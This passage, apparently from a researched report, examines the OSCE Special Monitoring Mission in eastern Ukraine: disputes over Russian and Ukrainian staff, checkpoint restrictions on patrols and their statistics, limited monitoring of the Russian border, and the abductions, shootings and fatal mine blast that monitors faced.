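None of the monitors were Ukrainian, but the mission had many more Ukrainian members than Russian ones. The 2018 status report lists 406 national staff, and the 2021 report lists 467, more than a third of all mission members. Some were interpreters, who could hear what monitors learned on the separatist side of the contact line.

In July 2016 the FSB announced that it had detained one of them, whom RFE/RL identified as Artem Shestakov, an interpreter. The FSB accused him of gathering intelligence while working in separatist-held parts of the Luhansk region. The Russian state news agency TASS said that in October and November 2015 he had given Ukrainian military intelligence the movements, car routes and telephone numbers of Pavel Dryomov, a Cossack commander in Luhansk. A car bomb killed Dryomov that December, and TASS blamed Ukrainian intelligence.

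According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission confirms one of its staff in Luhansk region*, the mission said in reply only that a local employee had been out of reach while on leave, that it now knew where he was, and that he was safe. The charge against Shestakov included dates and a named victim, but it came from the security service that was holding him, and the published accounts contain no independent evidence for it.

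Russia later accused national staff more generally of passing sensitive information to the Ukrainian army. After the 2022 invasion, it detained several of them on this ground. Three were still in custody in August 2025, when current and former colleagues appealed for their release in ULAG's *OSCE Current and Former Staff Members' Joint Letter* (2025).

The two sets of accusations were similar, but a Ukrainian interpreter who lived in Luhansk was at greater risk than a Russian monitor because he was within reach of the forces he was accused of betraying. The monitor had international status and his government's support, and the worst the mission could do was send him home.

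### Checks on nationality and the power to refuse a monitor

On 1 April 2015, Ukrainian soldiers at a checkpoint near Raihorodka, a government-held settlement 34 km north-west of Luhansk, insisted on knowing the nationalities of the monitors in a patrol vehicle. They let the patrol through after 15 minutes, once the monitors had answered. Soldiers at Volnovakha, in the Donetsk region, questioned another patrol about its members' citizenship the same day. The mission reported both incidents as restrictions on its movement, according to the Kyiv Post.

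The soldiers who asked about the monitors' nationalities probably wanted to know whether any of them were Russian. By asking, they challenged the mission's premise that anyone wearing the OSCE armband represented all 57 states. The patrol could have refused to answer on principle, but then it might not have reached the place it had set out to observe.

The mandate gave Ukraine no formal right to reject individual monitors. The promise of safe access in Decision 1117 made no exceptions based on nationality, and Ukraine's memorandum with the OSCE, as Zannier describes it, concerned the staff's privileges and immunities.

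Ukraine's behaviour also suggests that it had no veto over individual monitors. Its foreign minister, Pavlo Klimkin, said that "all Russians in the OSCE mission are spies", according to Niland's article. In late 2017 the government was planning to raise the question of reducing their number, which it would hardly have needed to do if it could have rejected them itself. Yet the mission had 39 Russian monitors in November 2017, September 2018 and March 2021. Ukraine's only formal power was to decline to request an extension of the mission, which would have sent all the monitors home.

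The armed formations had signed no agreement on the mission's status, so they had even less formal standing. But they also ran checkpoints, where guards who disliked one passenger could turn back the whole vehicle.

### Whether a party to the conflict should supply monitors

Niland argues that Russia should have supplied no monitors because it was a party to the conflict, the same reason Ukraine supplied none. SCEEUS likewise calls the permanent presence of Russian staff a "fundamental oddity" of the mission, given that the Kremlin had started the conflict and was still driving it.

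To apply this rule, the OSCE would have had to decide who the parties were, and it never officially treated Russia as one. Härtel and colleagues point out that this let Moscow take part in decisions about the conflict in ways that Kyiv could not. A rule barring nationals of "the parties" would have worked in Ukraine only if its text had named Russia, and Russia would have had to agree to that text.

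Critics of the mission thought the OSCE could bypass Russia's consent through consensus minus one, which its predecessor adopted in 1992. This principle allows the other states to act against a member without its agreement, and they have used it once, against Yugoslavia. Niland wanted the OSCE to revive it and suspend all Russian input into the mission. He conceded that Russia's allies in the organisation would be hard to persuade. Any one of them could have blocked the attempt. Even if it had succeeded, the monitors would still have needed to cross territory that Russian-backed forces controlled.

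The main argument for including Russian monitors is that their presence made the mission legitimate in the eyes of the separatists and so helped it do its work. Härtel and colleagues make this argument, although they are otherwise critical of Russia's influence. The separatists would have seen a mission made up only of Westerners as an arm of the governments supporting Kyiv. Nobody can test this, because no such mission tried to work in Donetsk. The armed formations heavily obstructed the mixed mission, but they did not expel it.

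Supporters of inclusion can also argue that a state is less likely to allow attacks on a mission in which its own citizens serve. The record offers little support for this, since armed groups abducted a Russian monitor along with his colleagues in 2014. Friedrich and Mackiewicz accept that monitors need security guarantees from both Russia and Ukraine, which favours an organisation that includes Russia, such as the OSCE or the UN. They also note that the detention of Ukrainian staff after 2022 casts doubt on the reliability of a Russian guarantee.

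A third benefit is that Moscow cannot easily dismiss the sighting of a tank as a Polish invention if a Russian monitor in the same vehicle also recorded it. Mixed patrols probably made individual observations more credible, although Russia still did not accept the overall conclusions they supported.

These benefits have to be weighed against the leaks, proved or not, and the distrust that the accusations caused among colleagues. The OSCE's failure to act decisively, which critics often blame on the Russian monitors too, came from Russia's overall influence and the need for consensus, according to Härtel and colleagues. Russia would have kept its seat and its veto even if every Russian monitor had gone home. The Russian monitors do not seem to have been able to suppress awkward findings. In September 2018, when it had 39 Russians on its staff, the mission published a drone sighting of ten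 covered lorries moving at night near the Russian border, in an area with no official crossing.

Friedrich and Mackiewicz recommended in 2025 that no state that is party to a conflict should contribute staff to the mission monitoring its ceasefire. They cautioned that excluding Russia "does not automatically mean" it can no longer influence mission members of other nationalities, so they also called for strict data security and for sharing information only with those who need it.

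In August 2021 the mission had 33 Russians and 53 monitors from Russia's formal military allies: Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. There is no published evidence against those 53 people. But anyone who would exclude Russians because their government might pressure them has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to a monitor from Belarus. Russia could object in turn to the 59 Americans, whose government was arming Ukraine. A mission that accepted every such objection would soon have been able to recruit only from neutral countries, whose citizens can also be bribed or blackmailed.

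Tighter control of information would have addressed the leaks more directly than a ban. Few people need to see a colleague's personnel file, and the mission could have restricted access to such files without offending any government. Patrol routes and field observations are harder to restrict, because patrol members must know where they are going and need to read each other's notes to catch mistakes. Some leaks of this kind are therefore unavoidable with mixed patrols.

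The recommendation to exclude Russians also depends on Russia consenting to a mission without having a place on its staff, though it tied the two together in 2014. Moscow might accept such a mission if it badly wanted a ceasefire, but conditions in 2026 were not promising. In *Die OSZE und Friedenssicherung in der Ukraine* (Friedrich, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), Julia Friedrich writes that a new mission would require Russia's consent and that this seemed completely unrealistic for the time being. Nadja Douglas, in the same issue, reports that Moscow now regards the OSCE as a tool of the "collective West", while the United States was pressing the organisation to involve Russia more. Tanner (2026), in *The OSCE in a Post-War Scenario in Ukraine*, expects the states negotiating a settlement to decide what the OSCE does in Ukraine. Russia would be one of those states, and they would presumably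 also decide who serves there.

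## How access was refused, delayed and made conditional

The Permanent Council had promised the monitors safe access throughout Ukraine, but armed men at roadblocks decided how far a patrol got. In March 2015 one commander tapped his assault rifle and told a patrol that "Mr. Kalashnikov decides who goes where", according to the OSCE's *Restrictions to SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments*. That report covers the first half of 2016, and the mission continued to publish totals in the same form, usually for six-month periods.

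### Four kinds of restriction

The mission sorted restrictions into denial of access, conditional access, delay and other impediments. A denial meant that monitors could not enter a place, pass a checkpoint or follow their planned route. In early 2017 a Ukrainian soldier turned a patrol away from a military compound, saying "Today is not a day for visitors", according to the OSCE's *Restrictions of SMM’s freedom of movement and other impediments* (2017).

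Access was conditional when a patrol could continue only if it accepted an escort, showed documents such as national passports, or let guards search its vehicles. The OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM’s Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2020) describes a case from September 2019, when members of the armed formations near Novoazovsk let monitors travel to a hospital to ask about civilian casualties, but only under escort.

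Patrols often waited while guards copied number plates or telephoned a superior, and the mission recorded a delay only when it judged the wait unreasonable. Near Stanytsia Luhanska, monitors refused two demands, including one to let guards inspect their luggage, and got through after 98 minutes without meeting either, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM members near Stanytsia Luhanska*.

"Other impediments" mostly meant interference with equipment, such as jamming a drone or shooting at it. From 20 May to 13 June 2016, armed men in Donetsk kept the power to a relay station disconnected, which disabled the mission's cameras at two hotspots.

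Denials were always the most common type of restriction, making up 56% of the total in the first half of 2016 and 71% in the second half of 2019.

The totals exclude cases where residents refused to talk to the mission. In areas held by the armed formations, hospital staff often refused to confirm that a civilian had been hurt without permission from those in control. In November 2018, those in control of part of the Luhansk region warned the mission in a letter not to approach schools and other institutions "without co-ordination". The OSCE counted 18 refusals to give information in the second half of 2019, mostly at hospitals and schools, but left them out of its statistics because it found the problem hard to quantify.

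### The yearly totals

The counting rules changed, so the totals are only roughly comparable. The 2016 totals include some cases of drone jamming, while those for 2019 and 2020 exclude jamming but include gunfire aimed at drones. From the second half of 2016, the thematic reports also left out the mined roads that patrols met almost every day. The 2020 figures come from the OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM’s Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021), and the two-week sample for 2021 comes from Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM’s freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). The table has no figures for 2018 and covers only part of 2017 and 2021.

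| Period | Restrictions | Government-controlled areas | Areas outside government control | How the figure was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 1,180 | 21% | 75% | 692 in the first half plus about 490 in the second; the other 4% were of unclear origin or arose between the two sides' positions |
| January to June 2017 | about 480 | 24% | 76% | One half-year |
| 2019 | about 1,020 | 9% | 91% | About 450 in the first half plus 566 in the second |
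| 2020 | about 850 | 4% | 95% | 655 in the first half plus 193 in the second; the rest arose between the two sides' positions |
| 25 January to 7 February 2021 | 22 | 1 case | 21 cases | Movement on the ground only |

The OSCE's reports give slightly different figures, 566 or 556 for late 2019 and 655 or 659 for early 2020, but the differences don't affect the pattern. The rate seems to have been higher later in 2021 than in the winter sample. Mikko Kinnunen, the OSCE's envoy to the Minsk talks, cited 39 violations of the mission's freedom of movement in two weeks of September, according to Mezha's *Over 250 ceasefire violations per day during September* (2021).

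The number of recorded restrictions could fall without access improving, because guards could only turn back a patrol that had set out. In the second half of 2020 the pandemic cut the number of patrols in eastern Ukraine by about 26%, and restrictions fell by more than two thirds. The armed formations had also closed the checkpoint near Verkhnoshyrokivske, in the south of the Donetsk region, where they had restricted patrols 108 times in the previous six months. The mission recorded three refusals there in early July and none afterwards, although the checkpoint was still shut.

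Restrictions were also much more common in some areas than the average suggests. In that half-year, the number of restrictions in eastern Ukraine was equal to about 4% of the number of patrols, but in the part of southern Donetsk region held by the armed formations, about 61% of patrols met at least one restriction.

### Reasons given at the checkpoints

Guards often told the monitors that there was demining or an "ongoing operation" in the area. Others cited orders from superiors, a military exercise, or the monitors' own safety. The OSCE called many of these reasons "spurious", and good evidence supports this. On one August day, guards near Verkhnoshyrokivske refused passage twice, once citing orders and security and once "engineering operations in the area", according to Ukrinform's *Invaders continue to deny SMM full access to certain areas of Donbas*. Ukrinform's *Militants restrict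 SMM’s freedom of movement in Donbas* (2020) reports that in January 2020, guards north of Petrivske cited "ongoing special operations" while civilian cars drove through in both directions.

Of the reasons guards gave for refusing access, "orders from superiors" was probably the most truthful. In late August 2016, members of the armed formations in the Luhansk region said they had been instructed not to stop the mission's patrols. In September, monitors reached one stretch of the border there without restriction for the first time since April 2015. In November and December, they met only three restrictions on 122 visits to border areas across the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. This quick improvement after a new instruction suggests that individual guards had not made the earlier refusals on their own initiative.

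The armed formations also wanted to know where patrols were going. On 68 occasions in the first half of 2016, they demanded to see the patrol plan and denied passage when the monitors refused. In May 2017 the mission learned that the formations had instructions to turn back any patrol that had not given advance notice. Such notice would have given commanders time to move anything they did not want the monitors to see. In late June the Russian representative in the JCCC, the joint Ukrainian and Russian military centre, said that the instructions for the Donetsk region had been withdrawn.

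In its report on early 2016, the OSCE wrote that the mission "can only assume" that any deliberate restriction was meant to conceal something. That assumption fits some cases well. On 17 February 2016 an armed man kept monitors out of a shooting range at Buhaivka, in the Luhansk region, and the next day aerial images showed 12 howitzers there in breach of the withdrawal lines. But a guard might also refuse because he feared spies or had received no instructions. The OSCE was more careful in its report on early 2017, where it found an intention to hide violations or weapons only "in some cases".

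The pandemic gave the armed formations a new reason to refuse access. On 21 March 2020 they began repeatedly refusing to let monitors cross the contact line in the Donetsk region, and in the first half of that year only 144 of 313 attempts there succeeded. Fear of infection was reasonable, and the mission itself sent many staff home, but the refusals continued after it introduced strict precautions. Later, patrols could cross only if they showed negative tests, let guards disinfect their vehicles or announced the crossing in advance. The restrictions in effect split the mission into three parts, and its staff in areas held by the armed formations ran short of colleagues and supplies.

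### Mines as an obstacle and an excuse

Demining was a good excuse for stopping patrols because the mines were real, and a patrol told of demining ahead could not safely drive on to check. After an explosion killed a member of a patrol in April 2017, the mission restricted its vehicles to asphalt and concrete. At that time, about 75% of the designated weapons sites were accessible only over unpaved ground. In late 2019, only about 53% of the sites were accessible.

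The signatories had banned new mines in the September 2014 Memorandum and later agreed to clear the old ones, but they did little to honor either commitment. In the second half of 2020, the mission saw more than 230 anti-tank mines for the first time in government-controlled parts of the Donetsk region, and assessed that they belonged to the Ukrainian army. It found a similar number in areas outside government control, which it assessed as belonging to the armed formations.

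In the summer of 2019, 12 Ukrainian anti-tank mines lay across the road through the Zolote disengagement area. Soldiers lifted them seven times to let the mission pass, then removed them permanently on 20 September. Further south on the same road, the armed formations had stretched a barrier that the mission described as "barely visible", and they refused repeated requests to remove it.

Other roads stayed shut for years. Mines on both sides kept patrols off the bridge at Shchastia, in the Luhansk region, and the mission had been unable to use the main road between Debaltseve and Svitlodarsk since early 2015. The yearly totals leave out these obstacles, which were the longest-lasting restrictions.

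### Zaichenko and the road to the south

Patrols entering the south of the Donetsk region from government territory crossed near Hnutove and first reached the armed formations' checkpoint near Verkhnoshyrokivske. Beyond it, guards at Zaichenko controlled access to Pikuzy and Sakhanka, two settlements near the front. Monitors also had to pass a checkpoint near Novoazovsk to reach the Russian border or the coastal town of Siedove.

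The mission had already met almost 80 restrictions in the area north-east of Mariupol in the second half of 2016. In June 2017, monitors flying a small drone near Zaichenko heard gunfire close to it. The next day they saw howitzers near the same spot, in breach of the withdrawal lines.

By late 2019, refusal had become routine. Between July and December, guards near Verkhnoshyrokivske turned patrols back 96 times and delayed them another 60. Patrols that got through were often stopped again farther on. Guards at Zaichenko refused passage 65 times, or more than once every three days, and those near Novoazovsk refused it 29 times. That October, guards at Zaichenko cited "ongoing demining activities" and concern for the monitors' safety, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM reports on freedom of movement restrictions in Donbas*. Guards near Novoazovsk cited orders while civilian vehicles passed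 in both directions.

The monitors got into Pikuzy only twice in those six months to examine damaged homes, and at least eight times they failed to reach weapons sites in the south. The 2014 Memorandum had banned heavy weapons from a zone marked out by Novoazovsk, Sakhanka and two other settlements and made the OSCE responsible for monitoring the ban, but patrols could not check the zone regularly.

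On 1 December 2020, an SMM patrol tried four checkpoints in the south, and guards turned it back at each one. Ukrinform's *Occupiers continue to restrict OSCE SMM movement in eastern Ukraine* reports that on 26 June 2021 an armed man near Zaichenko was still refusing monitors passage towards Pikuzy.

### The border with Russia

Ukraine had lost control of about 400 km of its border with Russia, and weapons and soldiers could cross it into the Donbas. The Minsk Protocol of September 2014 provided for permanent OSCE monitoring of the border, but the mission managed only occasional visits.

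| Period | Visits to border areas outside government control | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2016 | 253 | 82 |
| July to December 2016 | 408 | 40 |
| January to June 2017 | almost 400 | 18 |
| July to December 2020 | 160 | 36 |

Even an unrestricted visit generally lasted no more than an hour. Patrols had to drive long distances on poor roads, pass several checkpoints and return before dark. The mission wanted bases in towns nearer the border, but the people in control refused to guarantee the monitors' security. Monitors made 201 visits in the second half of 2019. If each had lasted a full hour, they would have averaged just over an hour of observation a day along 400 km of border.

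Near crossing points in the Luhansk region, armed men often told patrols to leave within minutes of their arrival. In the second half of 2020, they denied access on 32 of 55 visits to that part of the border. The Donetsk figure was much lower, at four denials on 105 visits, but guards at checkpoints further inland stopped many patrols before they got near the border.

An uneventful visit to the border was also weak evidence that nothing was happening there, because guards at several checkpoints had already seen the monitors coming and could have warned the people ahead. The OSCE observed that those who imposed restrictions could "pick and choose" what the mission saw. It repeatedly stated in its reports that the mission's work at the border did not amount to comprehensive and independent monitoring. Long-range drones covered some of the gap, mostly at night.

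A separate OSCE mission, the Observer Mission at the Russian Checkpoints Gukovo and Donetsk, worked on the Russian side of the border. It could watch only those two official crossing points. (This Donetsk is a Russian town, not the Ukrainian city.) Its observers could not see the rest of the border, including the stretch where the Special Monitoring Mission's drone had filmed covered lorries in 2018.

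The border observer mission depended on Russia repeatedly agreeing to short extensions, usually of four months. *Moscow blocks OSCE monitors to increase secrecy about its war against Ukraine* (Coynash, 2021) describes Russia's move to end the mission in September 2021. The mission closed at the end of that month. Coynash called the move a clear breach of the Minsk agreements and warned that it made a serious escalation more likely. The loss of information was probably small, since observers at two crossing points had never learned much about the other hundreds of kilometres of border. But the OSCE now had no permanent observers anywhere on that border, less than five months before the full-scale invasion.

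### Restrictions by Ukrainian forces

Ukrainian forces restricted the mission much less often than the armed formations did. In the second half of 2020, only 11 of the 193 restrictions in the whole conflict zone occurred on the government side, although the mission sent twice as many patrols into government-controlled parts of the Donetsk region as into the rest of the region.

The difference between the two sides was greatest on the roads. Of the 409 restrictions at checkpoints along the contact line in the second half of 2019, eight were in government-controlled areas. Ukrainian refusals were concentrated at weapons sites and military compounds. In the second half of 2016, 83 of the 121 restrictions on monitoring the withdrawal of weapons occurred on the government side. Soldiers refused the mission entry to one weapons holding area eight times in a row. December was the only month of 2016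 in which government-controlled areas had more restrictions overall than areas outside government control.

Comparing the number of restrictions at weapons sites is unfair to Ukraine because it had registered more sites and the monitors visited them more often. In the first half of 2017, the mission met 60 restrictions at sites on the government side and 66 on the other, but it made over three times as many visits to the government-controlled sites. The rate of restriction per visit was therefore less than a third of the rate on the other side.

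Suspicion of Russian monitors explains some of the Ukrainian refusals. In November and December 2016, soldiers denied access to weapons sites and compounds six times after patrol members would not reveal their nationalities. At two holding areas, soldiers admitted the mission only if no Russians were present.

Other refusals look more like attempts to hide weapons. On 9 May 2016, Ukrainian soldiers kept monitors out of a compound at Dmytrivka, in the Donetsk region, where the mission had recently seen six howitzers in breach of the withdrawal lines. Later that year they barred a patrol from a compound near Makedonivka where four rocket launchers were visible from the gate.

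Ukraine was somewhat more willing than the armed formations to correct problems. In 2017 its officers in the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination (JCCC) reported investigations, reprimands and removals of soldiers to the mission after several incidents, though the mission could not establish exactly what had been done. When the monitors asked both sides to make the road between Bohdanivka and Petrivske passable, Ukrainian forces laid concrete slabs over filled trenches, but the armed formations left a trench across their part.

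### What the mission could do about a refusal

A patrol stopped at a barrier could wait, argue, or call the JCCC. Calling sometimes worked: on 12 September 2016 a Ukrainian commander refused to open a storage site but relented 35 minutes after the mission contacted the JCCC. Three weeks later, when soldiers barred a patrol from a compound at Aslanove, the responsible JCCC officer stopped answering his telephone. On the other side of the contact line, in Pikuzy in January 2017, armed men refused to clear mines from a road while a Russian officer stood by and said he could not help.

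The Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination (JCCC) got patrols through about 40 times in the first half of 2017, when the mission recorded some 480 restrictions. The OSCE complained that JCCC officers often just passed information up their chain of command. After the Russian contingent left in December 2017, the centre had no officers on the side of the contact line where most refusals occurred.

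Monitors could also try again the next day, but the armed formations denied them access to Petrivske every day from 1 September to 7 October 2019. Each attempt took up a patrol that could have gone elsewhere, while refusing again took the guard little effort.

The mission's leaders wrote to the signatories about restrictions on the monitors' access, raised the problem in Minsk and Vienna, and appealed in public. In 2021 Sweden's foreign minister, Ann Linde, who was chairing the OSCE, condemned a "narrowing corridor" for the monitors' work, according to Ukrinform's *Linde condemns impediments to OSCE SMM’s activities in eastern Ukraine*. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Eastern Europe decries restrictions placed on monitors* (2021) reports that Daniela De Ridder, a German member of the assembly, demanded an end to new restrictions that October. Shortly before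 the 2022 invasion, the European Union urged Russia to ensure that all restrictions were lifted, according to Vindobona's *Ukraine Crisis*.

The signatories had agreed in September 2015 that restricting the monitors violated the Minsk agreements, but no breach of Minsk carried a penalty. Publicity put little pressure on the armed formations, which had no seat in the OSCE, or on Russia, which denied being a party to the conflict. Ukraine relied on Western support and had more reason to worry about its reputation, which may help explain its better record.

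The agreements did not treat a site that monitors could not enter as one that had failed inspection. A commander with banned howitzers at his site was therefore better off refusing entry, because the mission would report the refusal but could not report howitzers it had not seen.

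## Threats, abductions and attacks on monitors

A commander could also keep monitors away by threatening their safety, without formally refusing them access. The monitors were unarmed civilians, mostly on loan from their governments. Friedrich and Mackiewicz note that such missions are appealing partly because they carry little political risk for the states that send people. Even a small amount of danger can make a government that expects its monitors to come home safely want them moved back. In its first five years, the mission lost one member but twice sharply restricted where its patrols went.

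### Two patrols taken in May 2014

An armed group in Sloviansk, in the Donetsk region, took the first captives on 25 April 2014. They were foreign military inspectors who did not belong to the mission. Ukraine had invited them under the Vienna Document, an OSCE agreement that lets a state host visits to dispel worries about military activity. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Hostages for Trading* lists eight officers, four from Germany and the others from Sweden, Denmark, Poland and the Czech Republic. Neukirch writes that deputy chief monitor Mark Etherington led a team to Sloviansk almost every day to talk to the captors, until the captors released the last inspectors on 3 May.

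The mission then began sending the same monitors to the same areas, so that the men at the checkpoints would get to know them. But new checkpoints kept appearing without notice. On 26 May, the day after Ukraine's presidential election, the mission lost contact with four monitors from its Donetsk team. Two days later armed groups detained eleven more who were trying to leave the area outside government control, and freed them the same evening. On 29 May armed men in Sievierodonetsk stopped two vehicles carrying four monitors from the Luhansk team and a Ukrainian language assistant, according to the OSCE (2014).

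The eight missing monitors each came from a different country. The Donetsk patrol had Swiss, Estonian, Turkish and Danish members, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE re-establishes contact with missing monitors in southeastern Ukraine* (2014). The Luhansk patrol had German, Dutch, Spanish and Russian members.

The OSCE study of the mission's first five years gives conflicting figures for how long the two patrols were held. One passage gives 31 days for the Donetsk patrol and 26 for the Luhansk patrol, and another gives 32 days for both. The Donetsk patrol disappeared on 26 May and was released late on 26 June. That is 31 days, or 32 counting both the first and last days, as the OSCE (2014) did when it announced the release. The Luhansk patrol disappeared on 29 May and was released on 28 June, 30 days later, or "exactly one month" in the announcement by the OSCE (2014). The figure of 26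 days is probably a mistake.

Reports differed on who held the two patrols. Kyiv Post's *OSCE observers held captive by Russian Cossacks for weeks in Luhansk region* cites media and security sources who believed that Nikolay Kozitsyn, a Cossack leader, held both patrols. The news site Naharnet reported that a different militia appeared to have taken the second. The captors made no apparent demands, so the OSCE's lawyers treated the case as an abduction rather than a hostage-taking.

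The mission's leaders negotiated directly with the armed groups. Etherington, who was in Donetsk, could use the contacts he had made during the inspectors' case, while his fellow deputy, Alexander Hug, worked through Kyiv. The OSCE secretariat kept the captives' foreign ministries informed, and the Swiss chairmanship raised the matter with Moscow and Kyiv at the highest level. Heidi Tagliavini, the OSCE's envoy to the peace talks, appealed on television on the monitors' behalf.

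Alexander Borodai, prime minister of the self-proclaimed Donetsk republic, appeared beside the first four monitors freed when they reached Donetsk. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Rebels Free OSCE Hostages, Others Still Captive* (2014) calls their release an apparent goodwill gesture. On 27 June, European Union leaders demanded that Russia show it was working to calm the conflict. RFE/RL lists the monitors' release among the demands. The leaders also decided not to impose new sanctions immediately, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Rebels Free 4 OSCE Observers* (2014). The other four monitors were free the next day. Hug said that both releases had been unconditional. He may well have been right that the captors received nothing in return, but the timing suggests that Moscow had its own reasons to want the affair over.

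By then the mission had stopped operations in areas outside government control and left only a small group of monitors in the cities of Donetsk and Luhansk. In The Moscow Times' *OSCE Freezes Deployment to Eastern Ukraine After Kidnappings* (2014), Hug says that the mission had suspended its plan to double the number of observers to 500 because it was unwilling to endanger more people. He wanted weapons and checkpoints to disappear and monitors to be able to move freely before the mission returned to full strength in the east. If those conditions had been met, the region would hardly have needed monitors. The mission later grew again even though the conditions had not been met.

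The abductions also exposed how poorly the OSCE had prepared people for a war. It had picked the early monitors from their CVs alone and given them two days of induction. The mission had few armoured vehicles and no evacuation plans. From the autumn of 2014, new monitors had to pass a course with the Austrian armed forces before deploying. The course included an exercise in how to behave after capture. The mission also bought more armoured vehicles, hired more security staff and placed stress advisers with the eastern teams.

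### Shots at Pikuzy and Yasynuvata

On 24 February 2017, armed men fired near two patrols within about an hour and a quarter, according to the OSCE's *Spot Report by the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2017). In Pikuzy, two men in camouflage were talking to a monitor. One of them fired a round into the air, apparently to show that his rifle worked, and the patrol left.

The second patrol was at the edge of Yasynuvata, north of Donetsk, preparing to launch a small drone. The monitors heard three to five shots at close range and took cover behind a vehicle. Four men with assault rifles shouted at them to stand still. Two knelt and aimed while the other two advanced, and one picked up the drone. The monitors called out in Russian and English that they were from the OSCE. As the men withdrew, one of them fired another burst into the snow about five metres from the vehicle, and the patrol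 drove away.

The monitors had wanted to inspect the Donetsk water filtration station with the drone because it was reportedly being shelled. According to the OSCE study, a shell hit the station's chlorine store that day. Each tank held almost a tonne of chlorine, and an explosion in one would have released deadly gas. The gunmen fired a few shots, which hurt nobody but stopped the patrol from inspecting the station.

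Chief Monitor Ertuğrul Apakan condemned the shooting the same day and blamed members of the Donetsk "people's republic", according to the OSCE (2017). The mission also asked the JCCC, the joint Ukrainian and Russian military centre, to help recover the drone.

The JCCC had limited power to protect anyone. On 17 March, after it had arranged security guarantees, five mission members went to the same filtration station to monitor a local ceasefire for demining. Two Ukrainian officers and one Russian officer from the centre accompanied them, along with deminers from the armed formations. The patrol still came under fire, according to the mission's report, which the news site Censor.NET relayed in *Militants fired at OSCE SMM patrol near Yasynuvata on March 17*.

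### The mine near Pryshyb

On 23 April 2017, six mission members were driving back from a patrol in two armoured vehicles near Pryshyb, in the part of the Luhansk region held by the armed formations. At 11:17 an explosion wrecked the second vehicle. The blast killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic, and injured a German and a Czech, according to the Associated Press's *American monitor killed in Ukraine when mine hits vehicle* (2017).

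The Luhansk formations blamed the patrol for leaving the main road, calling this a breach of its mandate. The mission replied that it had used the secondary road before, Voice of America reported. The formations also accused Ukrainian forces, but the defence ministry in Kyiv "categorically" denied their involvement, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Kyiv denies Ukrainian troops' involvement in OSCE SMM vehicle blast* (2017). Hug refused to call the explosion an accident. In Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE SMM refuses to recognize explosion of its vehicle in Luhansk region*, he blamed those who had promised not to lay mines and said the vehicle had driven the same road two hours earlier.

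The OSCE asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which investigates possible breaches of the laws of war, to send an independent forensic team. The team examined the vehicle, the site and the medical evidence, and interviewed witnesses. According to the OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation*, the explosive was most likely a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine with a pressure fuze. The mine lay on a slight bend, where a vehicle's front and rear wheels follow slightly different paths, and it went off under the right rear of the vehicle. The difference in wheel paths may also explain how the patrol could have passed the mine safely on the way out.

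The investigators thought someone had probably laid the mine only a day or two earlier, though it might have been there for several days while other vehicles narrowly missed it. They considered it unlikely that the mission was the target, because its patrols seldom used the track, it had planned this patrol late, and there had been little opportunity to lay a mine during the patrol. But civilians often used the track, so laying an anti-vehicle mine there was indiscriminate and violated international humanitarian law.

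These conclusions rest on "reasonable probability" because the team reached the site so late that evidence might have been lost. The team also had no mandate to establish criminal responsibility (OSCE, 2017). The make of the mine does not show who laid it. The full report went only to the Permanent Council and the Secretary General, according to *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*.

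The mission sent no new monitors to the east for five months. A new rule also required its vehicles to stay on hard surfaces. This put most weapons sites out of reach and stopped technicians from repairing some of the mission's cameras. Apakan allowed exceptions after studying each case, partly so that monitors could still visit elderly people in villages without paved roads.

A mine that was probably not meant for the mission restricted its patrols more than most checkpoints did. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, but any commander who kept weapons at the end of a dirt track could see that monitors were now unlikely to drive there and that he would not have to turn them away.

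### Who decides how much danger is acceptable

An employer's duty of care is its obligation to take appropriate steps to protect its staff. The International Court of Justice applied the principle to the United Nations in 1949, and the OSCE's staff rules reflect it. A seconded monitor's home government may owe the same duty. After Stone's death, officials and governments debated how much responsibility the Secretary General, the Chief Monitor and the seconding states each had for the monitors' safety.

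The governments disagreed about how much risk was reasonable. According to the OSCE study, some wanted patrols at night, more forward bases and a constant presence around waterworks and power plants, while others were more cautious. Some publicly supported a mission active in dangerous places but were highly protective of their own nationals.

Some governments barred their secondees from high-risk areas, which could divide a mixed team. If two of a hub's six available monitors may not enter a village under fire, the hub can send the other four, who then face more of the danger, or call off the patrol. A patrol from one country's army would not have this problem, because a single government sets the limit for everyone in it.

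The cautious governments had some good reasons. Wittkowsky reports widespread complaints of poorly maintained vehicles, inadequate protective gear and broken communication equipment, which exposed staff to much greater risk than necessary. He thinks the mission, and to some extent the seconding states, underestimated what the duty of care required. Better equipment might have kept more patrols on the road by giving these governments less reason to hold their people back.

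The mission tried to make its decisions about danger more systematic. A task force set up in November 2017 produced new rules for planning patrols and assessing risk, which took effect in April 2018. In late 2018 the OSCE began developing a method to weigh the importance of each activity against its danger, so that managers could accept more risk for a vital task than for a routine one. The mission also created posts for a doctor and a psychologist, and made leave compulsory for people serving in hazardous areas.

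### The crowd outside the Donetsk hotel

In October 2021 the armed formations and their supporters confined monitors to their lodgings without firing a shot. They did this because Ukrainian forces had captured a member of the armed formations in the Zolote disengagement area on 13 October. Mission patrols were nearby on both sides of the contact line that day, monitoring a local ceasefire so that workers could clear vegetation along a road. They did not see the capture, according to the OSCE (2021), and the mission's rules did not allow it to report uncorroborated accounts from the two sides. The mission offered to help the two sides talk to each other.

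On 15 October people began gathering around the clock outside the Donetsk hotel where mission members lived. The next day about 200 protesters confronted the monitors and demanded the detained officer's release, according to Reuters' *Pro-Russian rebels call on OSCE to help secure release of officer detained* (2021), which adds that pro-Russian rebels had organised protests against the mission before. The monitors had no power to free a prisoner held by Ukraine, but the protesters may have hoped that the OSCE would press Kyiv to release him so that its own people could get out.

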